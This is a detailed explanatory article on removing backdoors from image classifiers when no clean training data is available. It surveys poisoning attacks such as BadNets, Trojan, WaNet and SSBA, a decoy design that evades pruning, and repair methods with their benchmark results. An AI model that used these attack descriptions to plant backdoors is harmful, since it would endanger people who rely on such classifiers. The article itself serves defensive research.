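# Removing backdoors from image classifiers without training data

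## Backdoored image classifiers and owners who have no training data

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as kinds of traffic sign or the names of a company's employees. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network gives the right labels to a large set of example images. A backdoor is a hidden rule in the trained network. When a certain pattern or change, called the trigger, appears in a picture, the network outputs a class the attacker chose, called the target class. The network performs normally on other pictures, so the owner has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

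Most methods for removing a backdoor need clean images, which are real images from the classifier's task that carry no trigger. Not every owner has them. A software firm may hold a network that hospitals trained on scans they cannot share, and a developer may download a face recognition network without the photographs it was trained on. Researchers have proposed several repairs that need only the network, and the reported results differ widely.

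### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that later work treats as the standard case. The attacker stamps a small pattern on copies of a random share of the training images, labels the copies as the target class, adds them to the training set and trains the network in the ordinary way. The stamped copies show many different objects and share only the pattern, so the easiest way to fit their labels is to associate the pattern with the target class. The attack leaves the network's architecture unchanged, and the learned rule is entirely in the weights.

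Gu and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as one of the triggers. They attacked all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit. The error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a clean network, and at most 0.09% of the digits with a trigger did not receive the attacker's label.

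They then used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. One trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who tests such a network on clean images gets a normal score and cannot detect the backdoor from it.

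These classifiers are convolutional networks, whose convolutional layers consist of channels that each detect one feature. The network applies a channel's filter, a small block of weights, at every position in the picture to produce a map of where the feature occurs. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic sign networks, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active if and only if the trigger was present. This is encouraging for repair, because switching off the affected channels might remove a backdoor that occupies only a few.

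Retraining only the final layers did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and trained new final layers on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, whereas the trigger lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by only 2.5 points.

### Patches, spread patterns and triggers that change with the image

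Attackers have since used many kinds of trigger. This matters for repair because many defences rely on assumptions about what a trigger looks like.

A patch trigger covers a small area of the image, as in BadNets. The Trojan attack, introduced by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, also uses a patch, but the attacker starts from someone else's trained network and, like the owners discussed here, can work without its training data. The attacker computes the pixel values inside a small stamp that most strongly activate a few chosen neurons, then retrains part of the network on images reconstructed from the network itself, with and without the stamp.

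A person who looks through a training set poisoned by BadNets will find stop signs labelled as speed limits. The clean-label attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) avoids this by stamping only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. Stamping alone fails because the network can recognise the object, so training does little to make it rely on the stamp. The attack therefore distorts the images slightly before stamping them, to make the object hard to classify.

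A spread trigger alters the whole image slightly. Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), mixes a faint second picture into the image. About 50 poisoned images in a face recognition training set of some 600,000 gave the attacker a success rate above 90%. SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), overlays faint wave-like stripes on images of the target class and keeps their labels. Keeping the labels means the attacker must alter a much larger share of the images, around a fifth of the target class or more in the paper's tests.

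*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched, instead of adding a pattern. In the paper's test with human inspectors, 38.6% of the warped images passed as genuine, compared with 8.7% of images with a patch.

Some attacks use a different trigger for each image. In the Input-aware attack, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), a second network generates the triggers, and training ensures that a trigger made for one image does not work on another. SSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), hides a short text string in the image as invisible noise that depends on the image. Li and colleagues argue that the main defences of the time all relied on every triggered image containing the same trigger. A defender who searches for a single pattern that sends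 any image to the target class will not find one, because these attacks have no such pattern.

These types overlap. WaNet counts as a spread trigger here because it applies one fixed warp to every picture, but the pixels that change depend on the picture. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences, lists WaNet as image-specific. It also includes LF, an invisible pattern over the whole image that appears in several tests of data-free repair.

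### What the defender has and lacks

*DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a defender who has full access to a network's weights and a diagnosis that it very probably contains a backdoor. The defender has no clean images and knows neither the trigger nor the target class, only that somebody can alter an image to change the network's classification. The defender wants a network that is as accurate as before on ordinary pictures and no longer reacts to the trigger.

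Other researchers describe almost the same situation. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, assume only that the network comes from a source the user cannot trust, not that the user knows it is backdoored. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, contrast their setting with the usual one, in which the defender has 5% of the clean training data. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, that would be 2,500 images. "Data-free" means that the defender has no real images from the task, labelled or unlabelled, but can still use random noise, synthetic pictures and unrelated photographs.

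Erasing a backdoor removes it from the network, while detecting it or filtering inputs leaves it in place. A detection method such as Neural Cleanse computes, for each class, the smallest patch that turns clean images into that class, and flags the network if one class needs an abnormally small patch. A filter such as STRIP lays other images over each incoming picture and treats an unchanged answer as a sign of a trigger, but the backdoor still works on any triggered picture the filter misses. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) still sorts defences into these types, along with the filtering of training data, which is of no use to an owner who never had the data.

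An owner with no data cannot use Neural Cleanse to detect a backdoor, because it needs clean images. Some detection methods need no clean data, and someone else might warn the owner. Otherwise, the owner repairs an untrusted network as a precaution, and any loss of accuracy also affects networks that have no backdoor.

Most erasing methods use one or more of three operations. Pruning switches off chosen channels by setting their weights to zero. Fine-tuning trains the finished network further, usually on a small dataset. Distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. These methods normally use clean images to choose the channels or as training examples.

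The field relies heavily on clean images. Of the 32 defences in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, only one, channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), repairs a finished network using nothing but the network itself. *GARD*, a November 2026 defence for models that learn from images and text together, still uses 20,000 clean images from the ImageNet collection. It also worked in a test without any images of the target class, but that test used nearly all of the 20,000 images.

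### Why the images may be missing

Privacy is the most common reason that owners have no training data. Hong and colleagues note that many countries have strict laws on access to facial images, financial records and medical information. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids the processing of health data, and of biometric data used to identify a person, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. An institution that may lawfully train a network on facial or medical images cannot simply give them to whoever later uses the network.

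Downloaded networks often come without their training data for the same reason, or because of copyright. Liu and colleagues observe that people willingly publish trained networks but usually don't release the datasets. Their main example is VGG-FACE, a face recognition network that anyone could download, and they designed their attack on the assumption that its training faces were unavailable. A defender who downloads the altered network lacks those faces too.

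In federated learning, many participants train a shared network on their own images and share only their updates, so nobody has the whole dataset. The central server that assembles the network may have no images at all, and a single malicious participant can plant a backdoor in it. Yan and colleagues point out that when attackers use invisible triggers, an owner who does collect images cannot be sure they are clean, and poisoned images would undermine the repair.

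These reasons do not apply to every owner. In the first scenario that Gu and colleagues consider, a customer sends a training set to an outside firm and keeps a separate set to check the result, so the customer has clean images. Yan and colleagues ask why an owner with plenty of clean data would not simply train a new network. The argument for data-free removal is therefore most convincing for people who have a network and little else, such as the operator of a federated server or a developer who builds on a downloaded model.

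### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers judge a repair by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as a conditional probability:

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class | true class of x ≠ target class ]

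Here f is the network, x a test image and T the operation that adds the trigger.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes. A backdoored network classifies 9,300 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 9,000 images outside the target class, and the network assigns 8,910 of them to the target class, so the attack success rate is 99%. The tester leaves out the 1,000 images in the target class because that is their correct label. If they were counted, a network without a backdoor would seem to have an attack success rate of nearly 10%.

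After a repair, the same network might classify 8,800 of 10,000 ordinary images correctly and send 900 of the 9,000 triggered images to the target class. Clean accuracy is then 88% and attack success rate is 10%. Some of the other 8,100 triggered images may still be misclassified. For example, the network might assign 6,300 to their true class and 1,800 to other wrong classes. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class, which is 70% here.

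An owner without data cannot measure clean accuracy or attack success rate. Clean accuracy requires labelled images from the task. Attack success rate requires images, the trigger and the target class, so clean images alone are not enough. Every repair has a strength, such as the number of channels to prune or the length of training, and a stronger repair usually removes more of the backdoor but also more of the accuracy. Yan and colleagues point out that a defender who cannot measure the attack success rate has to choose the most aggressive setting to be safe. Without labelled images, the defender also cannot measure how much accuracy that setting removes.

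Researchers are in a much better position than owners because they planted the backdoor themselves and so have the trigger. BackdoorBench's version of channel Lipschitz pruning, *defense.clp*, is an example. According to its documentation page, the pruning step uses only the weights, but the program also loads test images with the trigger and reports accuracy and attack success rate for the pruning threshold in use. Researchers can get these scores for a range of thresholds, while an owner has to pick one without seeing any of them.

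### BackdoorBench and what counts as success

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because papers often compared new methods with few earlier ones, on few datasets and under differing conditions. It provides common code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and the 2024 version reports results for 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning ratios, from 0.1% to 10% of the training images. Most defences removed BadNets easily, but most struggled with Blended, which is nearly as old. Most also did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets. Removing BadNets from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is therefore an easy test for a defence.

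Lin and colleagues use the benchmark's default settings and add a rule that a defence succeeds against an attack if clean accuracy falls by less than 10 percentage points and the attack success rate ends below 20%. The 20% threshold follows earlier work. By this rule, their own method, OTBR, succeeded in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset they tested.

The rule is lenient, since a repair could leave an attack success rate of 19% and still count as a success. Against SSBA on CIFAR-10, OTBR reduced clean accuracy from 92.88% to 85.27%, which about doubled the network's mistakes on ordinary pictures. Against WaNet it left an attack success rate of 10.93%, so roughly one triggered picture in nine still worked. That may be tolerable in a photo album, but if the classifier controls entry to a building, an attacker can try again with another photograph. The rule also ignores robust accuracy,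 so a repaired network may still put triggered stop signs in a wrong class other than the target.

A fixed limit of 10 points also means different things on different datasets. The table gives the clean accuracy that Wu and colleagues report for PreAct-ResNet18 after normal training without an attack. Lin and colleagues use this network design in their main comparison. The last column divides that accuracy by the number of classes, which gives roughly the number of points a network would lose if it stopped recognising one class.

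| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Points lost with one whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.65% | about 9.4 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 98.11% | about 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.97% | about 0.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 57.81% | about 0.3 |

On Tiny ImageNet, a loss just under the limit would mean the network loses about a sixth of its correct answers. The last column points to a worse possibility, that a repair could stop the network from ever predicting the target class, even for pictures that belong there. The attack success rate would then be zero, the loss of accuracy would stay under 10 points on all four datasets, and the repair would count as a success. Accuracy figures for each class would reveal this failure.

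## How fine-tuning and pruning use clean images to remove a backdoor

A defender can use clean images to locate the backdoor, meaning the channels that carry it or the trigger that activates it, and to restore accuracy lost in the repair. The defender can also use them to check the repaired network's accuracy, though not whether the trigger still works. The five repairs explained here differ mainly in which of these three ways they use the images. All five were in use by 2021, and later papers still compare new methods with them.

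### Fine-tuning and why a backdoor can survive it

Fine-tuning trains the network further on labelled clean images, without locating the backdoor. The defender hopes that the network will stop responding to the trigger, because none of these images reinforces the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, while the correct labels maintain its accuracy on ordinary images. The defender can also set some of the images aside to test the network.

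Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, gave a reason why fine-tuning on clean images can fail to remove a backdoor. In the networks they studied, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a training step changes a neuron's weights only if at least one training example activates it. Neurons that respond only to the trigger stay at zero on clean images, so fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic sign network, and from 77% to 43.5% on a network that recognises spoken digits. But on a face recognition network, fine-tuning alone lowered the rate from 100% to zero, so the backdoor there was presumably not confined to neurons that stay at zero on clean images.

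Wang, Yao and colleagues found similarly mixed results in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They fine-tuned six backdoored networks for one pass over clean images, usually a tenth of the training set. Attack success rates stayed above 93% in the four networks with a BadNets backdoor, but fell to 10.9% and 0% in the two face recognition networks with a Trojan backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan attack depends on a few specially tuned neurons, which a little training can disrupt, whereas BadNets adjusts every layer. Whether fine-tuning works therefore depends on the attack, which the defender does not know.

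### Locating the backdoor

In fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues proposed, the defender first looks for the silent neurons, which in a convolutional layer are channels. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activity of each channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then prunes the channels one at a time, starting with the quietest, and measures accuracy after each removal until it has fallen by a set amount. The defender needs labels for the images to measure accuracy, but not to rank the channels.

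In the three networks, pruning went through roughly three phases. The first channels removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next channels responded only to the trigger, so the attack success rate collapsed while accuracy held. After that, pruning removed channels that the network needed for clean inputs. The attack success rate collapsed only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the channels in the layer. When Liu and colleagues stopped at an accuracy loss of 4 points, the attack success rate was 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

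The same paper also describes an attack designed to defeat pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes the channels that are least active on clean images, and trains the backdoor into the channels that remain. The attacker then puts the removed channels back, adjusted so that they stay barely active. A defender who ranks channels by activity will prune these restored channels first. On the face recognition network, the backdoor kept working until pruning had pushed accuracy below 23%. Only some backdoors therefore rely on channels that are barely active on clean images, and an attacker who knows the defence can build one that doesn't.

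Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), from *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), instead selects channels to prune by their fragility. The defender makes small changes to the channels' weights, chosen to do as much damage as possible, and observes how the network's output on clean images changes. The defender then prunes the channels where a small change has a large effect, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. ANP therefore needs clean images to locate the backdoor. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, say that ANP also needs careful tuning for each attack.

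Neural Cleanse, which the previous section described as a detection method, locates the trigger before it locates any channels. The patch that it computes for each class t has a mask m, which sets how far the patch covers each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which gives the colours. An algorithm minimises

error( f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t ) + λ·|m|

over the clean images x. The first term falls as more images end up in class t, and the second keeps the patch small. The algorithm adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images. The abnormally small patch that gives away the target class is also an estimate of the trigger.

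The defender can compare the network's activity on clean images with and without the reconstructed trigger, then prune the neurons whose activity differs most. Alternatively, the defender can add the trigger to some of the clean images, keep their correct labels, and fine-tune on the mixture so that the network learns to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same six networks this way, adding the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the images. The attack success rate fell to 6.7% or less in every network, including the four where fine-tuning on clean images alone had left it above 93%. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Both experiments used the same images and differed only in the added trigger, so the comparison is good evidence that locating the backdoor helps remove it.

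Because the search favours small patches, it can miss large ones. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the target class once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14. It also flagged 23 classes that were not backdoor targets in a network that recognised 1,283 people, although repairing such classes lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

### Restoring accuracy

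The second step of fine-pruning is to fine-tune the pruned network on clean images, which lets the remaining channels take over the work of needed channels that pruning removed. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, accuracy after fine-pruning was at most 0.2 points lower than at the start. The attack success rate was 0% for faces, 2% for speech and 28.8% for traffic signs, where the attack was harder to defeat because any wrong class counted as a success.

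Combining pruning with fine-tuning also reduced the decoy attack's success rate to zero on faces and speech. Fine-tuning alone leaves a backdoor intact if it sits in channels that clean images barely activate, but pruning removes those channels. A backdoor that shares channels with ordinary images survives pruning, but because clean images activate those channels, fine-tuning can change them. This explanation assumes that fine-tuning a shared channel will remove the backdoor from it, and on traffic signs the decoy attack still succeeded 36.6% of the time.

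When the set of clean images is small, the network may also fit those images closely and forget what it knew about others. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) proposed NAD, which gives the network more guidance than labels alone. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on the clean images to serve as a teacher. The defender then trains the original network, the student, on the same images to both predict the correct labels and match the teacher's attention maps.

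An attention map shows which parts of an image produce strong activity in a layer. At each position, the method squares the output of every channel and adds up the squares. If A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps, the student minimises

classification error + β × Σ ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

where the sum runs over three points in the network and β sets the weight of the matching. Dividing each map by its own size means that only the pattern of attention counts. The aim is to draw the student's attention away from the features that the trigger uses. The clean images produce the teacher, the maps and the labels, so NAD depends on them at every step, although it never identifies particular channels as backdoored.

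With 5% of the clean training data, NAD reduced the mean attack success rate across six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% for fine-tuning and 67.00% for fine-pruning. Mean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. However, Li and colleagues chose β separately for each attack, which an owner could not do without knowing which attack the network contains.

Fine-tuning sometimes leaves a network more accurate than before the repair. Wang and colleagues tested two face recognition networks that the Trojan attack had damaged, and one pass of fine-tuning on clean images raised their accuracy from about 71% to 79.5%. Pruning without images cannot recover lost accuracy in this way.

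### Checking the result

To measure clean accuracy, the defender needs labelled images that were not used in the repair. If the defender sets aside 500 images and the network classifies 93% of them correctly, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, which is as large as many of the accuracy losses that papers report. Setting aside more images makes the measurement more precise but weakens the repair, because fewer images are left for training.

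The defender cannot measure the attack success rate with clean images alone, so most repairs use accuracy to decide when to stop. In fine-pruning, the 4-point limit is a guess about when pruning has removed the backdoor channels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defender cannot know how many channels to prune without knowing the backdoor.

With Neural Cleanse, the defender can instead measure how often the reconstructed trigger still works. This was reliable on a traffic sign network. As Wang and colleagues pruned more neurons, the success rates of the reconstructed and real triggers fell together. Both were near zero after 30% of the neurons had been pruned, which lowered accuracy by 5.06 points. On one of the Trojan networks, however, the reconstructed trigger worked on 10.1% of images after the same amount of pruning while the real one worked on 87.3%, so a defender who relied on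 the reconstructed trigger would have declared the network safe.

Even when measured correctly, the attack success rate can make a repair look more effective than it is. Yan and colleagues showed this by putting several copies of the trigger on one image. After NAD had repaired a network with a BadNets backdoor, a single 3 by 3 patch succeeded 7.08% of the time. Four copies, one in each corner, succeeded 84.34% of the time, and nine copies always succeeded. When the network was repaired by fine-tuning instead, the rates were 2.97%, 37.98% and 66.32%. Both repairs had weakened the network's response to the trigger without removing it, and the usual test with one trigger did not detect the remaining response.

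### How much accuracy it costs to forget a backdoor

How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends largely on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. A higher rate weakens the network's response to the trigger more, but also reduces its accuracy on ordinary images more. The defender can measure this loss of accuracy on held-out images but cannot tell when the backdoor is gone.

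Yan and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set. They used three attacks (BadNets, clean-label and Trojan), each with three patch sizes. Before repair, mean accuracy was 94.95% and the mean attack success rate was 87.31%. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 90.57% and attack success to 14.31%. The corresponding figures were 91.85% and 30.63% for fine-pruning, and 90.62% and 3.60% for NAD. NAD was the most dependable, with an attack success rate below 10% in all nine cases, but it nearly doubled mistakes on ordinary images.

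Results for the other two methods varied widely between triggers. Most of fine-tuning's average attack success rate of 14.31% comes from one network, with a 5 by 5 clean-label trigger, where the rate was still 96.41%. The other eight averaged about 4%. Fine-pruning left attack success rates between 67% and 70% for all three attacks with the 5 by 5 patch, but did much better on most of the smaller patches. An owner faces one unknown trigger, so the worst cases matter more than the average.

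Yan and colleagues also repeated the repairs at learning rates from 0.002 to 0.02 and plotted accuracy against attack success. In these plots, moderately effective removal lowered accuracy by about 7 points with 2,000 images and about 15 points with 500. Removing larger patches lowered accuracy more, by about 8 points for a 5 by 5 patch compared with about 5 points for a 2 by 2 patch. A learning rate high enough to remove the most persistent trigger therefore lowers accuracy more than necessary if the actual trigger is easier to remove.

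The same number of images was much less effective on CIFAR-100, where the networks had a BadNets backdoor and began with about 77% accuracy and attack success rates near 100%.

| Repair with 2,000 images | Accuracy, 3 by 3 patch | Attack success, 3 by 3 patch | Accuracy, 5 by 5 patch | Attack success, 5 by 5 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.30% | 99.99% | 77.29% | 99.83% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.55% | 86.51% | 68.49% | 91.48% |
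| NAD | 70.01% | 83.47% | 69.54% | 81.39% |

Both methods lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points and barely affected the backdoor. Two thousand images is only 20 per class on CIFAR-100, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, which probably explains part of the difference. Yan and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.001 here, a tenth of the rate in their main CIFAR-10 comparison. A higher rate might have removed more of the backdoor, but accuracy had already fallen a lot at the lower one.

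Knowing which class the backdoor targets makes the trade-off less severe. Yan and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the correct target class and 1,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10 it kept mean accuracy at 93.43%, about 3 points higher than fine-tuning or NAD, but its mean attack success rate was 19.66%, and 73.79% for the 5 by 5 clean-label trigger. Given the same class and images, generative distribution modelling, a related method that reconstructs a range of possible triggers instead of one, achieved 94.19% accuracy and 0.27% attack success. These conditions favour both methods, since an owner would first have to identify the target class.

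### Why the same repair scores differently from paper to paper

Zheng and colleagues tested the same methods on CIFAR-10 with only 500 clean images. They reported that fine-tuning and NAD reduced accuracy much less, and that fine-pruning reduced it by about the same amount. The table compares their means over seven attacks with the means from Yan and colleagues' main comparison, which used 2,000 images.

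| Repair | Accuracy, 2,000 images | Attack success, 2,000 images | Accuracy, 500 images | Attack success, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.95% | 87.31% | 94.03% | 98.72% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.57% | 14.31% | 92.47% | 36.07% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.85% | 30.63% | 90.82% | 39.29% |
| NAD | 90.62% | 3.60% | 92.78% | 3.67% |
| ANP | not tested | not tested | 92.54% | 18.23% |

A lower learning rate partly explains the difference in the fine-tuning results. Zheng and colleagues used a rate of 0.005, half that used for the 2,000-image results, and their networks retained more of what they had learned, including the backdoor. NAD's results are harder to explain. The method removed the backdoor about equally well in both papers, but it reduced accuracy by 1.25 points with 500 images and 4.33 points with 2,000.

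Tuning is a likely reason the two papers' results differ. Zheng and colleagues adjusted NAD's β, the share of channels that fine-pruning removes and ANP's pruning threshold to get the best performance from each method. Researchers can measure the attack success rate when they choose these settings, but an owner cannot. Yan and colleagues used one learning rate for all nine networks in their main comparison. Their results are therefore probably closer to what an owner should expect, while those of Zheng and colleagues are probably closer to what someone who already knows the attack could achieve. The two papers also tested different attacks, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

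The averages that Zheng and colleagues print for NAD do not match their individual results. The 3.67% in the table is the mean of the seven individual results, but the paper gives 4.30%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 1,000 clean images, the individual results give a mean attack success rate of 45.57% and a mean accuracy loss of 3.55 points, but the paper gives 62.13% and 6.76 points. NAD and ANP also have identical accuracy and attack success for three of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10. This may be a copying error, in which case the mean for at least one of the two methods is wrong.

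Both papers introduce a data-free method and use methods that need clean data as baselines, so the researchers have more reason to tune their own method thoroughly than to tune the baselines. This pattern is common in the literature. Fine-pruning left attack success rates between 0% and 37% in the paper that introduced it, but Li and colleagues reported a mean of 67% when they compared it with NAD. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, in turn found that NAD left a non-negligible attack success rate and lowered accuracy, and reported that their extension of NAD did better on both.

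Li and colleagues' poor result for pruning, a rival method, was not necessarily unfair. They explained that the last convolutional layer of their network had few channels, so ordinary features and the backdoor were probably mixed together and pruning could not separate them. Yan and colleagues criticised the NAD paper for its starting networks, which were only 81% to 86% accurate. The networks Yan and colleagues used were about 95% accurate. They argue that NAD's accuracy loss looked smaller than it would be in practice because the NAD paper's starting networks had not reached their full accuracy.

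### Results with 5% of the clean training data

Lin and colleagues offer the broadest comparison. They also had a data-free method to promote, but they ran every repair with BackdoorBench's default settings on the same 16 combinations of attack and dataset. Each repair that needs images received 5% of the clean training data. Besides fine-pruning, NAD and ANP, they tested two newer methods. i-BAU searches for changes to clean images that could act as triggers and trains the network to resist them. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) first raises the network's error on clean images, a step called unlearning, then uses the result to decide which channels to prune.

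The table gives mean clean accuracy followed by mean attack success rate. The last column uses the paper's lenient rule for success, which allows up to 10 points of lost accuracy and an attack success rate of up to 20%.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Successes out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.31% / 97.15% | 56.31% / 99.21% | 66.39% / 95.25% | |
| Fine-pruning | 92.23% / 58.74% | 52.31% / 52.91% | 65.51% / 6.77% | 8 |
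| NAD | 92.08% / 36.21% | 47.01% / 12.14% | 67.87% / 30.31% | 9 |
| ANP | 92.11% / 36.54% | 52.16% / 20.30% | 61.76% / 9.91% | 10 |
| i-BAU | 88.17% / 19.41% | 52.04% / 85.19% | 63.50% / 39.51% | 5 |
| RNP | 89.63% / 19.43% | 28.38% / 0.00% | 57.32% / 23.20% | 7 |

Clean images clearly helped to preserve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning, NAD and ANP reduced accuracy very little, and on CIFAR-100 NAD increased the networks' average accuracy. The methods were much less reliable at removing the backdoor. The most successful, ANP, failed in 6 of the 16 tests, and none was reliable on all three datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, RNP reduced the attack success rate to zero but also roughly halved the networks' accuracy.

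Three of NAD's four successes on Tiny ImageNet were also just inside the limit, with accuracy losses of between 9.5 and 9.9 points. A limit of 9 points would have reduced its total from nine successes to six.

All five methods failed in two of the 16 tests, SSBA on Tiny ImageNet and Blended on CIFAR-10. The Blended result is hard to reconcile with earlier work. With 2,500 clean images, NAD left an attack success rate of 97.69%. Zheng and colleagues had reported 1.61% for NAD against Blended on the same dataset, using only 500 images but with settings tuned for the purpose. For fine-pruning, the two figures were 99.26% and 3.24%. Clean images therefore make removal possible but do not guarantee it, and an owner who cannot measure the attack success rate would not know whether a repair had worked.

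## Pruning from the weights alone: channel Lipschitz pruning

The repairs described so far run clean images through the network to find the channels or the trigger behind a backdoor. Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, finds the channels from the weights instead. It needs no training and no guess about the target class. A trigger changes an image only slightly but changes the predicted class, so some channels must turn a small change in the input into a large change in their output. How sensitive a channel can be depends on the weights, which the owner has.

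### How the weights limit a channel's sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers: square each number, add up the squares and take the square root. L is therefore the largest factor by which g can magnify a difference between two inputs. If x is a clean picture and x′ is the same picture with a trigger, a channel's output can change by at most L times the size of the trigger.

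In an invented example, the trigger is a 3 by 3 patch on a CIFAR-10 picture. The picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of three colours at 32 by 32 pixels. The patch changes at most 27 of them, so its size is at most √27, or about 5.2. If the numbers in two unrelated pictures typically differ by 0.35, the pictures are about 19 apart. A channel would have to be nearly four times as sensitive to react to the patch as strongly as an ordinary channel reacts to a completely different picture. The argument also covers triggers spread across the whole picture, since changing every number by 0.08 gives a trigger of size 4.4.

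It is impractical to compute the exact constant for a deep network, so Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds fixed numbers, which cancel out when one output is subtracted from another. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch any input. This factor is the spectral norm of W, written σ(W). Between layers, the network sets negative numbers to zero, which never increases a difference. When functions follow one another, their largest magnifications multiply at most, so a network F with layers 1 to n satisfies

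L(F) ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₙ)

The same argument works for a single channel k in layer l. Its weights form one row wₖ of the matrix Wₗ, and the layers before it contribute their spectral norms:

L(channel k) ≤ ‖wₖ‖ · σ(W₁) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁)

The true constant can be much lower, because the differences one layer magnifies most may not be the ones the next layer magnifies most.

Every channel in a layer receives the same input, so the product of the earlier layers' norms is the same for all of them. The defender can therefore compare channels within a layer using only the norms of their own weights. If the earlier layers have spectral norms of 2 and 3, for example, channels with norms of 1.5 and 0.5 have bounds of 9 and 3. The first bound would be three times the second whatever the earlier layers' norms were.

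This shortcut also makes the method miss sensitivity that builds up gradually. If a backdoor made its channels only 10% more sensitive in each of 20 successive layers, the combined magnification would be about 6.7, but no channel would stand out in its own layer.

### From the bound to a pruning rule

Most modern convolutional networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which keeps each channel's outputs in a steady range. It subtracts a mean m from the channel's output, divides by a standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant. After training, these are all fixed numbers stored with the weights. Convolution and normalisation together multiply the input by (γ/s)·wₖ and add a constant, so Zheng and colleagues treat them as one layer and use the norm of the combined weights.

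Dividing by s may be part of why backdoor channels stand out. A channel that rarely responds to training images has a small s, so normalisation magnifies its response when the trigger appears. If so, a calculation that left out the normalisation, or used the wrong one, would lose much of the signal.

A convolution written out as a matrix is very large because it applies the same filter at every position. Zheng and colleagues therefore rearrange each channel's filter into a small matrix, with one row per input channel, and compute its spectral norm instead. The result is an approximation and no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

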